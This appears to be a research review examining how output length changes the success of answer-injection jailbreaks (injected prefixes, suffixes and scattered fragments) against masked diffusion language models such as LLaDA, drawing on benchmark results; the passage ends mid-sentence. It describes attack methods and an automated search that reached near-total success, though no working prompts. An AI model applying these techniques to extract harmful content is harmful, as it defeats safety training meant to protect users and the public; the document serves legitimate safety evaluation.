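# How output length changes the effect of injected text in jailbroken language models

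## What generation length and injected context mean

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as working instructions for a serious crime. Developers add refusals late in training, by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers and then adjusting it towards the answers people prefer. After this, the model usually responds to a harmful request with a short apology. Many jailbreaks reword the request or attach extra text to it. Others leave the request unchanged. Instead, someone inserts text into the model's answer, and the model continues from there. This injected context can come before the model's own words as a prefix, after them as a suffix, or between them in fragments.

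The attacker needs control over the answer space, which a chat window does not normally give. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats control over the start of an answer as a different threat model from jailbreaks that work through the prompt. But anyone who runs a downloaded model has such control, and Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustLDM* that companies now sell interfaces for filling gaps in existing text.

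Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the attacked model's answer as harmful. The judge is a rule or, more often, another language model. A looser measure, the harmful rate, is the share of answers the judge rates as harmful, whether or not anyone injected text. Researchers measure both rates on answers of a particular length, and for one kind of model the tester has to set that length before generation starts. If the effect of a few injected tokens depends on the length of the answer, then the choice of length affects the result.

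### How the two kinds of model write

Language models are still by and large autoregressive, as Dieleman (2026) observed in *Continuous diffusion language models*. An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, from left to right. If q stands for the request and xᵢ for the i-th token of the answer, each step draws from

p(xᵢ | q, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given the request and everything already written. The model appends the token and repeats, until it produces an end-of-text token or hits a limit that the user has set. It may never reach the limit. Nothing in the formula refers to the limit either, so with the same random draws, raising it from 128 to 1,024 tokens leaves the first 128 tokens exactly as they were. The longer answer contains the shorter one.

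This formula applies to an injected prefix without modification. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes the attack as fixing the first k answer tokens, so the model starts generating at token k + 1, conditioned on the request and those k tokens. A suffix has no effect here, because the formula does not condition tokens on text that comes after them.

A masked diffusion model works more like someone filling in a form. The best-known open example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. During training they hid a random share of each answer's tokens behind a mask symbol, and the model learned to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. To write an answer, the model starts from the request and a row of L masked positions, and fills the row over S denoising steps. At each step it computes, for every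 masked position at once,

p(xᵢ | q, x_V; L),

where V is the set of positions that already hold a token, on either side of position i. The sampling procedure keeps some of these predictions, normally the most confident ones, turns the others back into masks and runs the model again. With L = 512 and S = 256, a setting Nie and colleagues used, two tokens become final at each step. In LLaDA's usual procedure a token that has become final stays.

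The generation length, L, enters the formula. A diffusion model's input includes the masks, so 1,024 masked positions are a different input from 128, and the two answers can diverge at the first token. A long diffusion answer is therefore not just a short one with more text at the end, as readers used to autoregressive models might assume.

Injected tokens join the set V. A suffix is visible to every masked position from the first step, so diffusion models are vulnerable to an attack that does not affect autoregressive models.

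In practice the sampler often works through the row in blocks. With 256 positions and blocks of 64, the model fills four blocks from left to right, finishing each before it starts the next. It can fill the positions within a block in any order, so the procedure is partway between the two kinds of model. Using blocks can change accuracy greatly. Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA's instruction-tuned version with 512 positions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Accuracy was 12.9% when the sampler could pick the most confident predictions anywhere in the row, and 73.8% with blocks of 32.

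Some diffusion models don't need their output length set in advance. *Block Diffusion* (Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) lists fixed length as a limitation of earlier diffusion models and introduces a design that can write answers of flexible length. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a larger model, with 25.2 billion parameters, that refines text in blocks of 256 tokens and produces roughly 1,500 tokens a second on a single graphics processor. Most of the safety experiments, however, use LLaDA and its close relatives, whose output length is fixed.

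### How much of the answer is answer

When an answer is shorter than the fixed row of positions, LLaDA fills the rest with end-of-text tokens, which the software removes before anyone reads the result. LLaDA learned to do this in training. Nie and colleagues grouped answers of different lengths into batches, padded the shorter ones with end-of-text tokens, and trained the model to predict the padding along with everything else.

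So an answer has two lengths. The generation length is the number of positions laid out, and the effective length is the number of tokens left once the padding at the end has gone. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Variable-Length Denoising for Diffusion Large Language Models*, measured both for LLaDA's instruction-tuned version on GSM8K:

| Generation length | Average effective length | Share of positions used | Accuracy |
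|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 62 | 97.1% | 48.0% |
| 128 | 124 | 97.0% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 234 | 91.2% | 77.6% |
| 512 | 287 | 56.0% | 83.3% |
| 1,024 | 284 | 27.7% | 83.8% |
| 2,048 | 294 | 14.4% | 82.6% |

At generation lengths up to 256 positions, the model uses nearly all the available positions, and its low accuracy at 64 suggests that 64 is too few. Answers stop growing beyond 512 positions, and the average answer is three tokens shorter at 1,024 than at 512. A test on these problems "at 1,024 tokens" would therefore test answers about 284 tokens long, followed by about 740 tokens of padding.

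The point where answers stop growing depends on the task. With the same 1,024 positions, Li and colleagues found an average effective length of 583 tokens on harder competition maths and 641 on a set of programming problems. Many harmful requests ask for long instructions, so their answers may stop growing at a different length from answers to school maths problems. A safety study would therefore have to report the effective length of its own answers.

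The effect of generation length also depends on the sampler, so the same model can show different trends. *Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaDA's answers became shorter as it was given more positions, and that its accuracy fell substantially at 512 and collapsed at 1,024. In extreme cases the model wrote a word or two and then only end-of-text tokens. Nie and colleagues, using blocks of 32, had seen almost no change on GSM8K, with accuracy of 75.3%, 73.8% and 75.3% at 256, 512 and 1,024 positions. Block size seems to account for most of the difference. *VoidPadding* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) held the length at 512 and enlarged only the blocks, from 64 to 512, and LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 76.80% to 28.43%.

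Longer generation may reduce accuracy even without this collapse. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that LLaDA reasoned less accurately with 256 positions than with 64, whereas Li and colleagues saw a gain of almost 30 points over the same range. The tasks were different, and neither result looks safe to generalise. Both show that generation length can change a model's performance even without an attack, so any comparison of attacks across lengths has to allow for that.

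Papers use the term "canvas length" differently. In *VoidPadding*, it means what generation length means here, the number of positions in the whole row. *Sumi* (2026), which describes a diffusion model that starts from random tokens instead of masks, separates the two terms. Its canvas is always 2,048 positions, while its generation length is the number of positions in which the model may write, as few as 64 for GSM8K.

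### Dilution, and why a small share can matter

The simplest reason to expect injected context to weaken in a long answer is dilution, because the amount of injected text stays the same while the text around it grows. In a hypothetical example, ten injected tokens make up 7.8% of a 128-token answer, 3.9% of a 256-token one, 2.0% at 512 and about 1% at 1,024. If the injection's influence were proportional to its share of the text, it would be one-eighth as strong in the longest answer as in the shortest.

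The injected tokens' share of the answer depends on what one counts. If the 1,024 positions hold only 284 tokens of answer, the ten injected tokens make up 3.5% of what a reader sees. At the first denoising step, every other position is blank, so they are the only answer text, whatever the value of L. Once the model has written 90 tokens of its own, they make up a tenth of the text. In an autoregressive model, the share also shrinks as the answer gets longer, and the token limit does not affect it.

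A more serious problem is that the injected text's share of the answer is a poor measure of its influence. The injection affects the first tokens the model writes, and those tokens become context for the next ones. By the time the injected words are 1% of the answer, they may already have pushed much of the other 99% in the same direction.

The padding collapse in LLaDA is a harmless case of this, and Liu and colleagues worked out its mathematics. Let F(m) be the share of training answers that are at most m tokens long. On an empty row, the model's probability of an end-of-text token at position i comes close to F(i − 1), the share of training answers that end before that position. If every position from r onwards already holds an end-of-text token, only training answers shorter than r tokens fit the pattern, so in the idealised model the probability at an earlier position i rises to F(i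 − 1) / F(r − 1). With invented values of F(i − 1) = 0.30 and F(r − 1) = 0.51, it rises from 30% to 59%. End-of-text is now the most likely token at that position, so the model writes it, and it becomes part of the context too.

Liu and colleagues also tested the mechanism on one collapsed answer by stopping the model from attending to end-of-text tokens it had already written. The first of these tokens still appeared, but they no longer spread, and the model solved the problem correctly. This is a single case about padding, but the step it isolates, attending to tokens already written, also matters for injected context, because a masked diffusion model treats every token in V as context, whoever put it there.

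For harmful requests the evidence is more direct. *DiffuGuard* (2025), a paper on defending diffusion models, describes an experiment that forced the first tokens of the answer. One word of agreement raised the attack success rate by 76.9%, and one word of apology lowered it by 24.3%. One token is less than 1% of a 128-token answer. The experimenters also inserted the apology at different stages of the process and found that the early steps were decisive.

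Some results contradict dilution. In *A2D* (2025), another defence paper, the attack success rate against an ordinary instruction-tuned diffusion model rose with answer length. Versions with extra safety training did not follow this pattern. One had a higher rate at 64 positions than at 128 or 256, while another had a markedly high rate at 256. Dilution is best treated as a hypothesis that holds for some combinations of model, attack and length.

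### Three ways success can fall

If an attack succeeds less often at 1,024 tokens than at 256, at least three things could have happened in the answers, and they have different implications for safety.

The model may start to follow the injected text, then revert to refusing. This would be the most reassuring outcome because it would mean that safety training still acts deep inside an answer, although there is reason to think that it works mainly on the opening tokens. The refusal need not contain an apology. *A2D* trains the model to refuse by writing end-of-text tokens, which can leave an answer of only a few words. Such an answer looks much like the padding collapse that Kim and colleagues found on ordinary questions, so a tester cannot tell from its length alone whether the model refused.

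The text may instead have drifted from carrying out the request to discussing it in general terms, while staying fluent and on topic. Mo and colleagues noticed this with some longer suffixes. The model has not refused in this case, and a slightly different injection might bring the harmful content back.

In the remaining case, the text degenerates into repetition or meaningless tokens, which Mo and colleagues also report for their longest answers. The judge finds nothing harmful because the text is unusable. A fall in the success rate then reflects the model's difficulty in writing long answers, and a model that wrote them better could reverse the fall even if its tendency to comply stayed the same.

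## A benchmark that varied answer length from 128 to 1,024 tokens

The *TrustLDM* benchmark includes a direct test of answer length. Mo and colleagues built it to measure the safety, privacy and fairness of masked diffusion models when someone else has already written part of the answer. They also varied several other settings, some of which matter a good deal for interpreting the length results.

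### Models, requests and injected text

The benchmark covers the instruction-tuned versions of four open models. LLaDA and LLaDA-MoE were trained from scratch as diffusion models, LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA trained further with reinforcement learning, and Dream's developers adapted it from an autoregressive model. To test safety, Mo and colleagues used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and the 100 misuse requests in JailbreakBench, two standard collections. GPT-4o judged the answers using JailbreakBench's instructions.

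By default, the model filled 256 positions in blocks of 64 over 256 denoising steps, or one token per step. The temperature was 0, so the model always chose its most likely token.

The benchmark ran each request under six conditions. In the empty condition, the model received only the request and a blank row. Three conditions added only a suffix, which a separate language model wrote. The "safe" suffix warned about the harm the task could do. The short suffix, of one sentence, and the long suffix, of about three, encouraged the model to comply. The last two conditions combined the short or the long suffix with a prefix that agreed to the request.

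Mo and colleagues also ran every test in six decoding orders, which determine the position the model fills next within a block. The random, left-to-right, and right-to-left orders ignore the model's predictions. The other three fill the positions with the most certain predictions first, measuring certainty by the probability of the top token (confidence), its lead over the runner-up (margin), or how concentrated the whole distribution is (entropy).

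### Harmful rates at the default length

Without injected text, every model averaged 3% or less on both sets of requests. On AdvBench, the short suffix raised the rate to 73% for LLaDA and 72% for LLaDA-1.5, but only to 9% for LLaDA-MoE and 11% for Dream. Adding the prefix narrowed the gap, raising the rates to 90%, 93%, 59% and 60%, respectively. Even the warning raised LLaDA's rate to 36%. Mercury Edit 2, a commercial model, went from 0% on both sets to 70% on AdvBench and 74% on JailbreakBench when it received the prefix and the long suffix.

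Longer injected text did not consistently have a stronger effect. LLaDA's harmful rate on AdvBench was 61% with the long suffix, 12 points lower than with the short one, whereas Dream's was 27%, 16 points higher. Mo and colleagues attribute the lower rate in the LLaDA models to the drift into general discussion mentioned earlier. If influence depended on the injected text's share of the answer, the long suffix would have had a stronger effect in every model.

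Block size had little effect, with none of LLaDA's averages changing by more than 6 points between blocks of 16 and blocks of 128. The block-size runs also give a rough check on repeatability, because a model that fills one token per step from left to right should give identical answers at temperature 0 whatever the block size. The left-to-right rates still varied by up to 4 points on AdvBench, or two answers in 50. The judge is the most likely source, and differences of this size between lengths probably mean nothing.

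### What happened as the answers grew

For the length test, Mo and colleagues laid out 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 positions. They do not name the model, but the 256-position results match LLaDA's main results in every condition and decoding order, so the test appears to cover LLaDA alone. These are the harmful rates, averaged over the six orders:

| Injected context | Requests | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
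|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | AdvBench | 0% | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| None | JailbreakBench | 0% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Safe suffix | AdvBench | 7% | 36% | 58% | 22% |
| Safe suffix | JailbreakBench | 4% | 29% | 56% | 32% |
| Short suffix | AdvBench | 57% | 73% | 78% | 35% |
| Short suffix | JailbreakBench | 52% | 73% | 70% | 41% |
| Long suffix | AdvBench | 33% | 61% | 75% | 32% |
| Long suffix | JailbreakBench | 30% | 56% | 71% | 38% |
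| Prefix and short suffix | AdvBench | 84% | 90% | 73% | 33% |
| Prefix and short suffix | JailbreakBench | 80% | 87% | 74% | 40% |
| Prefix and long suffix | AdvBench | 74% | 87% | 77% | 36% |
| Prefix and long suffix | JailbreakBench | 74% | 88% | 76% | 41% |

With nothing injected, the rate rose as answer length increased to 1,024 tokens. With the long suffix, it peaked at 512 tokens and then fell by about half. With the short suffix, it peaked at 512 on AdvBench and 256 on JailbreakBench. With both a prefix and a suffix, it peaked at 256.

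Dilution does not fit the first part of this pattern. From 128 to 512 positions, the suffix's share of the row shrank to roughly a quarter or a third of its original size, but the harmful rate with the long suffix more than doubled on both sets. Only the fall at 1,024 looks like dilution, and Mo and colleagues attribute most of that fall to the degeneration they saw when they inspected the answers.

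Mo and colleagues publish one pair of LLaDA's answers to the same harmful request as an illustration. The answer at 256 positions is a numbered list in mostly readable sentences, followed by a disclaimer. The answer at 1,024 opens with a garbled disclaimer and then repeats a single ungrammatical sentence until the end. The example makes the explanation believable, but they don't report how many answers broke down like this, so it is unknown how much of the fall degeneration accounts for.

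It is also unclear whether the pattern extends to other models. *A2D* tested a different collection of plain harmful requests at 512 positions and measured a harmful rate of 14.6% for LLaDA but 0.2% for Dream. The rise without injected text may therefore be much smaller in Dream, or absent.

### How precise are rates from 50 requests?

If a share p of N independent answers is harmful, the standard error of that share is

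√(p(1 − p) / N),

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a rate of 50% on 50 requests, the standard error is 7.1 points, so the interval runs from about 36% to 64%, or 14 points either way. With JailbreakBench's 100 requests it is about 10 points either way.

The formula works badly for small test sets, especially when the rate is near zero. With no harmful answers, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certain to be 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many small evaluations and found that with 100 questions these "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and keeps a sensible width even when the observed rate is near either limit. For 0 harmful answers out of 50, its upper limit is 1.96² / (50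 + 1.96²), or 7.1%. So the 0% on AdvBench at 128 positions is compatible with a true rate of several per cent.

Averaging over six decoding orders helps less than it might seem, because every order ran on the same 50 requests. Some requests are easier to get past a model than others, whatever the order. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of one request under two different orders, and all orders have the same rate, the variance of the average is

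(p(1 − p) / 50) × (1 + 5ρ) / 6.

At a rate of 50%, the interval would be about 6 points either way if the correlation were zero, the same as for 300 separate requests. It would be 11 points if the correlation were 0.5, and the full 14 if it were 1. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters is unreliable when the test set is small.

On the most cautious assumption, that the six orders add no information, the difference between 73% and 78% for the short suffix on AdvBench has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The peak could therefore be at 256 or 512, and the order is reversed on JailbreakBench. The fall from 78% to 35% is far outside the margin. The long suffix gained 14 points between 256 and 512 on AdvBench and 15 on JailbreakBench. The AdvBench gain alone would not be convincing, but the similar gain on JailbreakBench makes a real increase likely.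 Comparing the same requests across lengths would give tighter estimates, but it requires the individual outcomes as well as the averages.

### Decoding order and the number of steps

The averages combine six decoding orders that behaved very differently. On JailbreakBench, LLaDA's harmful rates were:

| Decoding order | None, 256 | None, 512 | None, 1,024 | Prefix and long suffix, 256 | Prefix and long suffix, 512 | Prefix and long suffix, 1,024 |
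|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 5% | 19% | 82% | 88% | 61% |
| Left to right | 2% | 11% | 5% | 91% | 64% | 16% |
| Right to left | 0% | 3% | 2% | 81% | 42% | 1% |
| Entropy | 1% | 8% | 17% | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Confidence | 2% | 9% | 22% | 88% | 85% | 53% |
| Margin | 1% | 4% | 19% | 94% | 91% | 66% |

With the prefix and long suffix, the average peaked at 256 positions, mostly because of the two decoding orders that move in a fixed direction. It fell by 12 points between 256 and 512 positions, and nearly all of that drop came from these two orders. Left to right and right to left together dropped from 86% to 53%, while the other four orders went from 89% to 88%, a change within sampling error.

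With this context, every order had a lower rate at 1,024 positions than at 256, but the margin order was still at 66% when right to left had fallen to 1%. With a suffix alone, the margin order's rate fell from 70% to 68% with the short suffix and rose from 55% to 62% with the long one. Testing only that order would not have suggested that long answers defeat the attack. The published example of a broken answer comes from the left-to-right order, one of the two that failed most.

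The number of denoising steps may explain part of this. Mo and colleagues give a default of 256 steps but don't say whether they raised it for longer answers. If they kept it at 256, the model filled four tokens per step in a 1,024-token answer. That alone would lower quality, because a model chooses the tokens within one step independently of each other (*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (2025) lists incoherent, repetitive and degenerate text among the results of too few steps.

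The differences between the orders fit this suspicion. A model moving in a fixed direction would have to choose four neighbouring tokens at once, each without knowing the other three, and neighbouring words depend on each other most. A random order usually scatters the four across a block. The random order was among the weakest with this context at 256 positions, where the model fills one token per step, but was second only to the margin order at 1,024.

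Outside evidence also suggests that the fixed-direction orders need not fail at 512 positions. *A2D* tested LLaDA at that length with an attack that rewords the request and leaves the answer blank. Left to right reached 71.3% and right to left 76.9%, against 73.1% to 76.3% for the other three orders tested. In the school-maths runs described earlier, the number of steps grew in proportion to the length, and LLaDA's accuracy barely changed between 256 and 1,024 positions. This doesn't prove that Mo and colleagues held the steps fixed, but until someone repeats their test with the steps scaled to the length, the fall at 1,024 could come from the longer row, coarser sampling, or both.

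Mo and colleagues treat 1,024 positions as a poor setting for an attacker because of the quality problem, so they limited their automated search to 128, 256 and 512 positions. The search revises the injected text and picks the decoding order and length for each request. It makes quick drafts with few steps, then regenerates the best candidates with more steps to improve their quality. It reached harmful rates of 98% to 100% on all four models.

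### What privacy and fairness add

The privacy and fairness tests require much shorter outputs, so they help separate dilution from degeneration. If the injected text were losing its influence in the rows with long outputs, it should also lose influence in these tests.

In the privacy test, the model manages a small database of contact details, and a third party asks for an entry. The answer counts as a leak only if it contains the exact private information. In the fairness test, the model predicts whether a person described by census data earns more than $50,000, answering yes or no before giving its reasons. The injected text links gender to income. Mo and colleagues measured the largest gap in the model's accuracy between men and women with the same true income label. The gap ranges from 0%, which means equal treatment, to 100%, which means that for one income label the model is always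 right about one gender and always wrong about the other.

| Injected context | Harmful rate, AdvBench: 256 → 1,024 | Leakage rate: 256 → 1,024 | Gender gap: 256 → 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% → 13% | 52% → 48% | 12% → 9% |
| Long suffix | 61% → 32% | 85% → 20% | 99% → 94% |
| Prefix and long suffix | 87% → 36% | 92% → 71% | 100% → 98% |

The leakage figures here are means recalculated from the six decoding orders, because several published averages do not match their rows. The published leakage rates for 512 positions all look unreliable. In the four conditions without a prefix, 15 of the 16 values for random, entropy, confidence and margin equal the 256-position values to three decimal places, and the right-to-left values exactly match those of LLaDA-1.5 at 256. These look like copying errors, so the claim that leakage is highest at 256 and 512 is hard to rely on. The fall between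 256 and 1,024 does not depend on the 512-position values.

The fairness results are the benchmark's clearest evidence against dilution. A suffix of a few sentences, placed after a row of 1,024 positions, still produced a gender gap of 94%. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, as expected if the model's predictions followed gender and little else. The injected text lost almost none of its influence over the verdict. Unlike in the safety test, the verdict is a single word near the start, so later text can deteriorate without changing it. Mo and colleagues noticed that the reasoning became slightly worse in long answers.

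The privacy results are harder to explain. With nothing injected, the model leaked nearly as often at 1,024 positions as at 256, so a long row alone does not stop it from writing a phone number. With the long suffix, leakage fell to 20%, well below the rate with no injection. Mo and colleagues again blame low-quality answers, and their example of a long answer is a few words followed by one word repeated to the end. But this breakdown seems to need both a long row and a suffix.

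One possible reason is that the suffix prevents the model from stopping. With a blank row, LLaDA can pad out a short answer with end-of-text tokens. If the row already ends with readable text, those tokens would be out of place before it, and the model has to stretch a one-line answer over 1,024 positions. An agreeing prefix would then help because it prompts the model to give the private detail immediately, before the text degenerates. Leakage with both prefix and suffix was still 71%, which is consistent with this explanation. Mo and colleagues did not test it, but counting the end-of-text tokens in the answers would be a simple check.

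### Do longer answers simply give more chances to fail?

Degeneration cannot explain why the harmful rate rises with length when nothing is injected. Mo and colleagues suggest that longer answers give the model more opportunities to drift into unsafe content. The simplest version of this idea treats a 1,024-token answer as four stretches of 256 tokens, each as likely to be harmful as a whole 256-token answer. If the stretches are independent and each is harmful with probability p, the chance that at least one is harmful is

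1 − (1 − p)⁴.

On JailbreakBench, p was 1%, so the predicted rate was 3.9%, well short of the observed 14%. On AdvBench, p was 3%, so the predicted rate was 11.5%, close to the observed 13%.

The explanation fails even without the assumption of independence. However the stretches depend on each other, the chance that at least one of the four is harmful cannot exceed 4p, which is 4% on JailbreakBench. Dependence probably makes the chance lower than it would be if the stretches were independent. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that refusal signals in diffusion models concentrate in the early denoising steps and the first positions of the answer, and that early commitments strongly affect the final output. *A2D* compared the predictions of safety-trained LLaDA models with those of the untuned base model as harmful answers to 150 requests were filled in. The predictions differed strongly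 in the first steps but quickly became similar. If an answer that opens with a refusal tends to remain one, and an answer that opens harmfully meets little resistance later, then four stretches are hardly more likely than one to produce a harmful answer.

The idea could still be right, given the sampling error. One harmful answer in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.4% by the Wilson interval, and a rate of 3.7% per stretch would produce 14%. Comparing the decoding orders is a harder test. Confidence order and left-to-right order had the same harmful rates at 256 positions, 2% on JailbreakBench and 4% on AdvBench, so the formula predicts 7.8% and 15.1% for both orders at 1,024. Confidence order reached 22% on both sets, while left-to-right order reached 5% and 4%. Broken text may well explain the low left-to-right rates, but it cannot explain why the confidence-order rates exceeded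 the prediction on both sets.

The calculation also assumes that the first 256 tokens of a long answer are the same as the short answer. But in a diffusion model, a longer row may change how the answer opens. If a longer answer only gives harmful text more chances to appear, about 1% of the JailbreakBench answers at 1,024 positions should be harmful within their first 256 tokens, and the other harmful answers should become harmful later. If the longer row makes LLaDA less likely to refuse, the rate in those first 256 tokens should be well above 1%. Judging those tokens separately would distinguish these explanations without generating new answers.

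## Injected text at fixed places compared with text spread through the answer

Mo and colleagues varied the length of the answer but always kept the injected text at its edges. A more direct test of dilution would keep the amount of injected text constant and change its position. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models*. In both versions of their attack, the attacker places a few short fragments among the blank positions, and the model fills in the rest. In the spread-out version, the gaps between fragments widen as the answer gets longer, so the fragments always span the whole answer. In the fixed-place version, the fragments stay in the same positions, and a longer answer only adds blank positions after the last one.

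They tested two versions of LLaDA, the base model before instruction tuning and the instruction-tuned model. They also tested MMaDA, a diffusion model that handles images as well as text, in a base version and in MixCoT, a version fine-tuned to write out its reasoning. These are the success rates for the fixed-place version, with a language model as the judge:

| Model | 128 tokens | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
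|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Base | 58% | 66% | 50% | 30% |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 58% | 80% | 80% | 54% |
| MMaDA-Base | 78% | 88% | 82% | 50% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 78% | 94% | 90% | 66% |

Every model did worse at 1,024 tokens than at 256, by 26 to 38 points. Nearly all the rates in these tests are even numbers, which is consistent with 50 requests per test. With so few requests, the margin of error on each drop is about 15 to 18 points, so all four drops look real. The changes between 256 and 512 tokens are within the margin of error.

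Zhang and colleagues report that length had little effect on the tuned models when the injected text was spread through the answer, with success above 95% on MMaDA-MixCoT. They do not make this claim about the base models, so the contrast with text injected at fixed places is clear for only two of the four models.

The two versions also ran under different settings. The fixed-place tests used blocks of 32 and a guidance scale of 2.0, while the spread-out tests used blocks of 64 and a scale of 1.0. The guidance scale controls how strongly the request steers the output. At 256 tokens, switching the fixed-place version to either of the spread-out settings changed the tuned models' results by at most 8 points. Nobody has checked whether this is also true at 1,024 tokens.

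### Share or distance?

The contrast supports dilution because it links the loss to where the text is injected. If these models simply wrote badly at 1,024 tokens, the fixed and spread versions should both have suffered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that guidance concentrated in one region loses its effect on the rest of a long answer.

This dilution differs from that in the earlier ten-token example, where influence was proportional to the injected text's share of the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the spread-out version as adjusting the spacing of the fragments to the answer's length. If the number of fragments stays the same, their share falls to a quarter of its earlier value in both versions as the answer grows from 256 to 1,024 tokens. If influence were proportional to share, both versions would then weaken equally. Adding fragments didn't reliably help. In a separate test,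 all four models had a lower success rate with the largest number of fragments than with the next largest.

Distance to the nearest injected fragment better captures the contrast between fixed and spread-out placement. Suppose, for illustration, that the last fixed fragment ends at position 100. The end of the answer is then 156 positions from that fragment at 256 tokens and 924 positions away at 1,024. Four evenly spaced fragments would keep every position in the 1,024-token answer within about 128 positions of a fragment. On these numbers, spreading the fragments through a 1,024-token answer keeps the model about as close to injected text as fixed fragments do in a 256-token answer.

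There is some independent evidence that influence falls with distance. *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026) describes a measurement on a small masked diffusion model. The experimenters took a masked position, replaced all visible text more than d tokens away, and compared the model's two predictions using the total variation distance,

½ Σᵥ |p(v) − p′(v)|,

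where p(v) and p′(v) are the probabilities of token v before and after the replacement. The result is 0 if the distant text makes no difference and 1 if the predictions have nothing in common. Over distances from 1 to 64 tokens, the average fell quickly, but the worst case did not. Most distant text hardly matters, then, though some of it can matter a great deal. The income suffix in Mo and colleagues' fairness test looks like such an exception, since it controlled a verdict near the other end of a 1,024-position row.

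Positions far from any text may also start with little information about the topic. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) gave a model a request followed by 128 masked positions and examined its first predictions. Near the request, the model predicted words specific to the topic. Further away, it increasingly predicted common words, punctuation and end-of-text tokens. The pattern appeared across 100 prompts. In a long answer with fragments at fixed places, most positions would start with these generic predictions, whereas fragments spread through the answer give distant positions specific text to connect to.

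A longer row could weaken injected text even at a constant distance, because it starts with more masks. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) found that masked diffusion models favour nearby context over distant context, and that adding many masks made models trained from scratch worse at using the context they had. Training the models to give the same predictions whatever the number of masks greatly reduced the harm from extra masks.

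None of this explains why every model had a lower success rate at 128 tokens than at 256. At 128 tokens, the fragments take up the largest share of the answer, and no position is far from them. A 128-token answer may be too short to include enough harmful detail for the judge to count it as a success.

### What the failed answers looked like

Zhang and colleagues found that the failed long answers typically began coherently, then continued with repetitive, meaningless tokens up to the length limit. They attribute this to a conflict between the injected fragments, which guide only part of the answer, and the model's training to produce a consistent whole. In their account, the fragments push the model towards text unlike its training data, and a long answer provides too little corrective information for the model to recover.

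The model then assigns very high confidence to trivial repeated tokens, so the sampler keeps them instead of masking them again, and they become context for further repetition. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the outputs. Tracking the model's confidence as an answer breaks down would test it.

Without injected text, LLaDA-Instruct usually gives a short refusal followed by padding. Degenerate answers instead ramble on to the last position, which suggests that the injected text still has some effect. It may no longer guide the content but still keep the model from stopping.

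The base models have not had the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse, so returning refusals are unlikely to explain why LLaDA-Base's success rate fell by more than half between 256 and 1,024 tokens. Some refusals may have returned in the tuned models, as Zhang and colleagues observed after a different kind of injection, but the similar falls in the base models show that a large drop can happen without them.

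### Eight tokens per step

The number of denoising steps is a possible confound, as it was in Mo and colleagues' length test. Zhang and colleagues list 128 steps as the standard setting for the fixed-place tests and treat steps and length as separate variables. They give no step count for the length test, but it presumably stayed at 128. If so, the model filled one token per step in a 128-token answer, two at 256 tokens, four at 512 and eight at 1,024.

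They also varied the number of steps at a constant 256 tokens, again with fixed fragments:

| Model | 256 steps (1 token each) | 128 steps (2) | 64 steps (4) | 32 steps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Base | 54% | 66% | 62% | 50.5% |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 76% | 80% | 82% | 58.5% |
| MMaDA-Base | 60% | 90% | 62% | 64% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 84% | 94% | 90% | 80% |

Going from two tokens per step to eight, with answer length unchanged, led to drops of 15.5 points in LLaDA-Base, 21.5 in LLaDA-Instruct, 26 in MMaDA-Base and 14 in MMaDA-MixCoT. Lengthening the answer from 256 to 1,024 tokens led to drops of 36, 26, 38 and 28 points, in the same order. If the effects add up, coarser sampling could account for 43%, 83%, 68% and 50% of the drop with length, respectively.

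The MMaDA-Base figure is doubtful. Four sets of results include the standard setting (256 tokens, 128 steps, blocks of 32 and guidance of 2.0). The other three models have the same rate in all four, but MMaDA-Base has 90%, 88%, 64% and 88%. If 64% is right, the coarser sampling did not lower its rate.

The two tests can also be combined to compare different lengths at the same number of tokens per step, assuming that the length test did use 128 steps throughout:

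| Tokens per step | Lengths compared | LLaDA-Base | LLaDA-Instruct | MMaDA-Base | MMaDA-MixCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 → 256 | 58% → 54% | 58% → 76% | 78% → 60% | 78% → 84% |
| 4 | 256 → 512 | 62% → 50% | 82% → 80% | 62% → 82% | 90% → 90% |
| 8 | 256 → 1,024 | 50.5% → 30% | 58.5% → 54% | 64% → 50% | 80% → 66% |

At one token per step, success rose with length in two models and fell in the other two, and the changes were also mixed at four. At eight, success fell in all four models, by 13 points on average with or without MMaDA-Base. With 50 requests, the margin of error on each difference at eight tokens per step is 17 to 19 points, so only LLaDA-Base's fall of 20.5 clearly exceeds it. Success fell by only 4.5 points in LLaDA-Instruct, the model closest to the one in Mo and colleagues' length test, and most of its apparent sensitivity to length could come from the sampling.

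### Why the same pace is not a complete control

Even the 13 points that remain may not come from dilution. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, analysed the error that arises when a model chooses several tokens at once without knowing the others. If a model writes the whole answer Y to a request X in one step, even an ideal model's error is at least

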